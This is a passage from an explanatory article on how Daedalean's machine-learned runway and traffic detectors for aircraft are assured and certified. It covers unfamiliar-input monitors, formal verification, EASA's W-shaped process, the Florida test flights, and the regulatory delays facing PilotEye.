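Van Dijk proposes to address the remaining gap with a monitor that rejects unfamiliar input. He told Head in 2019 that a network faced with something completely new must respond, "I have no idea what I'm seeing here", instead of reporting a landing strip at random. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee on new data requires checking the input. If the monitor works, an undetected error becomes a failure the pilot knows about, which lowers its rating in the traffic system from hazardous to minor.

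The landing system has a monitor of this kind. It scores each picture for how unusual it is and rejects those above a threshold, which the developers set based on the training pictures' scores. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on pictures that the runway detector had wrongly selected in flight. Its precision was 98.6 percent and its recall 96.4 percent. The genuine runways it rejected were very distant, very close or hard to see, so this caution means the system switches itself off in some of the cases where a pilot would most like help.

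These figures are good, but they cover only the unfamiliar pictures that the developers managed to collect. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the unfamiliar pictures a camera might take, so the monitor reduces *d* by an unknown amount. It may reduce *d* less for the traffic system, because an odd-looking aircraft a few pixels wide hardly changes a picture of otherwise ordinary sky.

### Proof instead of sampling

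Formal methods can check some properties without sampling. EASA (2024) cites its ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace as earlier work on the benefits of these methods. The project used the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last.

An engineer checking a traffic detector might take a picture of a Cessna and ask whether the network still detects the aircraft if every pixel becomes up to 2 percent lighter or darker. A solver turns the network's arithmetic into constraints and searches for a change within that range that makes the network miss the aircraft. If it proves that no such change exists, the network detects the aircraft in every picture in the range, including those nobody has tested. Unlike an average error rate, such a proof addresses the sensitivity to small changes that van Dijk's point about determinism leaves open.

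Formal verification is difficult to scale. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow, limited to small networks of simple design, and unable to handle realistic aerospace models. The EASA study, however, found that some methods can handle large networks by using approximations, which makes them less precise. It also found that most of what engineers can prove is local, meaning it holds only near a chosen input. Proofs about the whole input range are feasible mainly for networks with few inputs, and a single tile from the traffic camera contains 786,432 input values.

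A local proof also covers only changes that an engineer can express as arithmetic, such as slightly brighter pixels. A different aircraft half hidden by haze is hard to specify this way. The study recommends combining formal methods with statistical tests, but engineers who do so must still choose which images to use in the proofs.

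## How data management and learning assurance work, and what regulators have accepted

An error rate means little if the developers tuned the network on the test pictures, or if the people who labelled those pictures overlooked every glider. Learning assurance is the planned and documented work that has to rule out such mistakes. EASA and Daedalean arranged this work in a W-shaped process. In the usual V-shaped cycle, engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests. The W joins two Vs, since developers train a network and verify it in the laboratory, then move it to the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

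### Requirements and data

Engineers first decide what the system must do and in what conditions. Cima and colleagues want the traffic system to work with the aircraft banked up to 60 degrees and pitched up to 30, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset. Engineers then assign some of the requirements to the network. Before anyone flies to collect data, reviewers check the list of conditions for any that are missing, such as snow on the ground.

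Daedalean has described the next steps most fully for its landing system, though they apply equally to detecting traffic. Balduzzi and colleagues set numerical limits on the brightness, contrast and distance at which the network had to recognise a runway, and these limits determined which pictures the team needed. They separately handled the software that runs the network. It had to process a picture in under five milliseconds, an ordinary requirement that developers can meet under DO-178C.

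The team put every flight recording into an archive where people could add and read files but not change or delete them. A program calculated a short fingerprint of each file, called an MD5 hash, and every processed file carried the fingerprints of the files it came from. A reviewer can therefore trace the trained network back to the original flights. This record exposes corrupted files and mixed-up versions, but it is weaker against deliberate tampering because researchers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

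Annotators then label the pictures in batches, and the development team inspects a random sample of each batch. The inspectors may accept or reject a batch but not correct it, since correcting only the sample would leave errors in the rest of the batch. Systematic errors are the most dangerous. If the annotators never marked gliders, the network would learn to ignore them, and the test would count each missed glider as a correct result. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the labels with independent data, such as satellite position tracks.

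The developers also divide the pictures into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set for the final verification. They have to keep all the pictures from a flight in the same set, because two pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network that has learned one will do well on the other. In Daedalean's process, the team marks some recordings as test data right after collection, and nobody labels or studies them until the final verification. Ideally a different team assembles the test set from the written requirements. If the two teams collect noticeably different pictures, the requirements were probably ambiguous.

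### Training and two rounds of verification

Before training, the developers write down how they will measure the network's performance and what result they need. For a network that detects other aircraft, they might set the maximum share it can miss at the distance where a pilot still has time to turn. Because the target is on record, they cannot later switch to a measure that makes the network look better.

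Engineers log the purpose and settings of each training run, including the starting point for its random numbers, so that another engineer can repeat it. They also plot the error on the training and validation pictures during training. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the network is memorising the training pictures.

In the first round of verification, the developers run the chosen network on the test set. They compare the result with the target and look for patterns in the errors, because a network can have a good average and still miss most helicopters in front of woodland. The safety engineers need these patterns for the hazard analysis.

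The developers then freeze the network and convert it for the aircraft's computer. For PilotEye, Daedalean designed its own processor on a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The developers measure the network's errors again on this hardware, along with its speed and memory use. They also test it together with the tracking program, because errors that looked harmless in single pictures may disrupt tracking.

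Finally, reviewers confirm that no test images were used in training, that the data match the requirements, and that the network on the aircraft is the one the team verified. Engineers also test the whole system against its original requirements. Daedalean does this on a laboratory bench, using hundreds of scenarios created from real or simulated video, such as another aircraft approaching at 150 knots.

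An auditor can check all of this from the records. But if the engineers forgot to include a condition in the requirements, every later step may still succeed without it.

### Why van Dijk rules out learning in flight

All this evidence applies to one fixed set of weights. If networks kept learning in service, each aircraft would soon have a different network, and the test results would no longer apply to any of them. A network might also learn the wrong thing. After hundreds of hours of empty sky, for example, it could become less likely to report an aircraft.

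AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reports that the FAA classifies the system as machine-learned rather than machine-learning, meaning that it does not learn in flight. Daedalean tests each update before mechanics install it on the ground. The drawback is that, until the next update, the network repeats a mistake whenever the same situation recurs. Pilots' flights might supply useful examples, but Scerri's *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025) reports that Bas Gouverneur, then the company's chief executive, said Daedalean did not yet collect them.

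### Two studies on paper and two flights in Florida

EASA and Daedalean developed the W-shaped process in two projects of about ten months each. EASA uses such partnerships to learn about new technology early and to find gaps in its rules. The first project ended in March 2020 and mainly covered data, training and generalization, with the landing system as its example. The second ended in May 2021 and added the move to flight hardware, explainability and the safety assessment, with the traffic system as its example. After the first project, EASA called the process a "key enabler" for certifying machine learning. But neither project was a certification exercise, and the second report carries a disclaimer that nobody should expect future approval because of it.

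The FAA-funded study tried the process on a working prototype. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its wing made two flights and eighteen approaches in Florida, and two FAA staff members were invited to observe from on board. On the first approach, to a runway in the network's training data, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out. For most of the descent, its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path measured by GPS.

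Runways the network had never seen are the better test. The system did well on five of seven approaches to them, including three into severe glare. On the other two, it also detected a parallel runway and could not determine which was the right one. It flagged its estimates as too uncertain and gave no guidance, which is the safer way to fail. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. During sharp turns, it lost the runway for a few seconds because the prototype's computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds. The FAA pilots also reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. Balduzzi and colleagues answer that the last landing took place in light well below the system's limits.

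They conclude that the system performed well, which is fair for a prototype. But even eighteen perfect approaches would only have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about 15 percent of approaches.

The study also left out two parts of the process it was testing. The monitor for unfamiliar pictures was unfinished, so the team switched it off for the flights. More seriously, the project had no test set, because collecting and labelling one would have taken too much time and money. The developers used validation pictures instead, including some from runways they had kept out of training. In one evaluation during training, the median error in locating the near end of the runway was 1.6 pixels on familiar runways and 17.3 on the excluded ones. The network also estimates its own uncertainty. If those estimates are accurate, about 68 percent of its errors should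 fall within one standard deviation of zero. Only 27 percent did for this measurement on the excluded runways, so the network was far too confident there. The process revealed the problem, but the study could not show that a network had passed the whole process.

### What the authorities have taken up

EASA (2021) confirmed that it used findings from both projects when it drafted its first guidance on machine learning. The draft appeared in April 2021 and covered systems that assist a person. Van Dijk told Aviation Today that Daedalean now had "at least enough to file a real application". EASA issued the guidance that December to help applicants prepare until it had formal rules. According to Avionics News, the guidance describes the W-shaped process and requires compliance with it, though "requires" is a little strong for interim guidance.

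The second issue followed on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, and added systems that cooperate with people. In June 2026 EASA extended the guidance again, to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Binding rules are taking longer. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation opened in November 2025, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

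The FAA has committed itself to less than EASA has. In its 2024 roadmap, it accepts that the behaviour of such a system is "learned, rather than designed", a phrase quoted in AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. But the roadmap is a plan of work and doesn't give applicants a list of objectives to meet, as EASA's guidance does.

Both authorities could eventually accept an industry standard as a means of compliance. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, and in 2021 expected to publish it by the end of 2022. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of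 31 December 2026.

The draft supports van Dijk on several points. The committee agrees that nobody can trace a network's detailed design directly to what the system is supposed to do, treats safety in machine learning as a matter of measured performance and acceptable error, and excludes networks that learn in service. However, EUROCAE's page still describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which van Dijk would dispute.

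The draft is also limited to level C, so it covers PilotEye but not uses of the same technology that need level B, such as some on commuter aeroplanes.

### Daedalean's part in writing the guidance

Daedalean helped develop the process EASA would use to judge its products. The company employed seven of the thirteen people who wrote the second EASA-Daedalean report, and it owns the copyright. One of the seven, Ian Whittington, became its head of certification, responsible for making sure its documents follow the W-shaped process. EASA's 2021 guidance used Daedalean's landing system as an example. The conflict of interest is greater in the FAA study, because Daedalean did the work and wrote the report. FAA staff watched the flights, but Daedalean itself concluded that the system performed well.

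This is a reason for caution, but not for dismissing the work. Industry experts help write most aviation standards because regulators seldom have enough specialists in a new technology. EASA's staff wrote the second report with Daedalean's staff, and EASA put its draft guidance out for public comment. The FAA study also discloses the missing test set and the river that looked like a runway.

Van Dijk told Aviation Today in 2021 that "the last word on obtaining certification is the regulator, not us". In a 2020 webinar covered by the same publication, he rejected the attitude that "the old regulator should step aside", and said that giving a neural network system a free pass would be a big mistake because the first accident would have massive repercussions. He also wants a company's own engineers to try to prove that a system is unsafe before they accept it.

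These statements are to his credit, but they do not remove the conflict, which matters most where the process relies on judgment, such as deciding how much data is enough or which conditions to include. An authority could reduce the conflict by having an independent organisation collect the test pictures and withhold them from the developer. The W-shaped process only recommends a different team, which may work for the same company.

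### PilotEye's missed dates

PilotEye is the first real test of all this. In December 2021 the avionics maker Avidyne, Daedalean's partner, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model. EASA was to validate the work in parallel. Van Dijk told TechRadar that he expected the certificate in 2023. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reports that the company later expected it by the end of 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's largely promotional article gave the expected date as the end of that year.

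At that point, the authorities had completed two of four audits. In a software project, these normally cover the plans, the development work, the verification results and a final review. The statistical evidence central to van Dijk's argument belongs mainly to the third audit, which AOPA reported was due to begin in summer 2025. Passing the first two suggests that the authorities found the plans and development work acceptable, but does not show that they accepted the verification results.

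In October 2025 AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Between then and early December 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement that PilotEye or any other safety-critical learned component had been certified at any level.

No authority has publicly rejected van Dijk's approach, and the delay does not refute his argument. The industry standard is also about four years late, and Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project. The two authorities were also following each other's progress to stay aligned. Avidyne's founder had warned, according to Aerospace Testing International, that the system's novelty put the schedule at risk. Destinus's takeover may also have changed the company's priorities.

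The missed dates count against van Dijk's forecasts. In 2021 he said that "nothing should stand in the way" now that EASA had published its draft guidance. Five years later, outsiders cannot tell whether the project is waiting for rules, money or better evidence. His argument would be seriously weakened if an authority examined the test results and concluded that no practical amount of such evidence would be enough.
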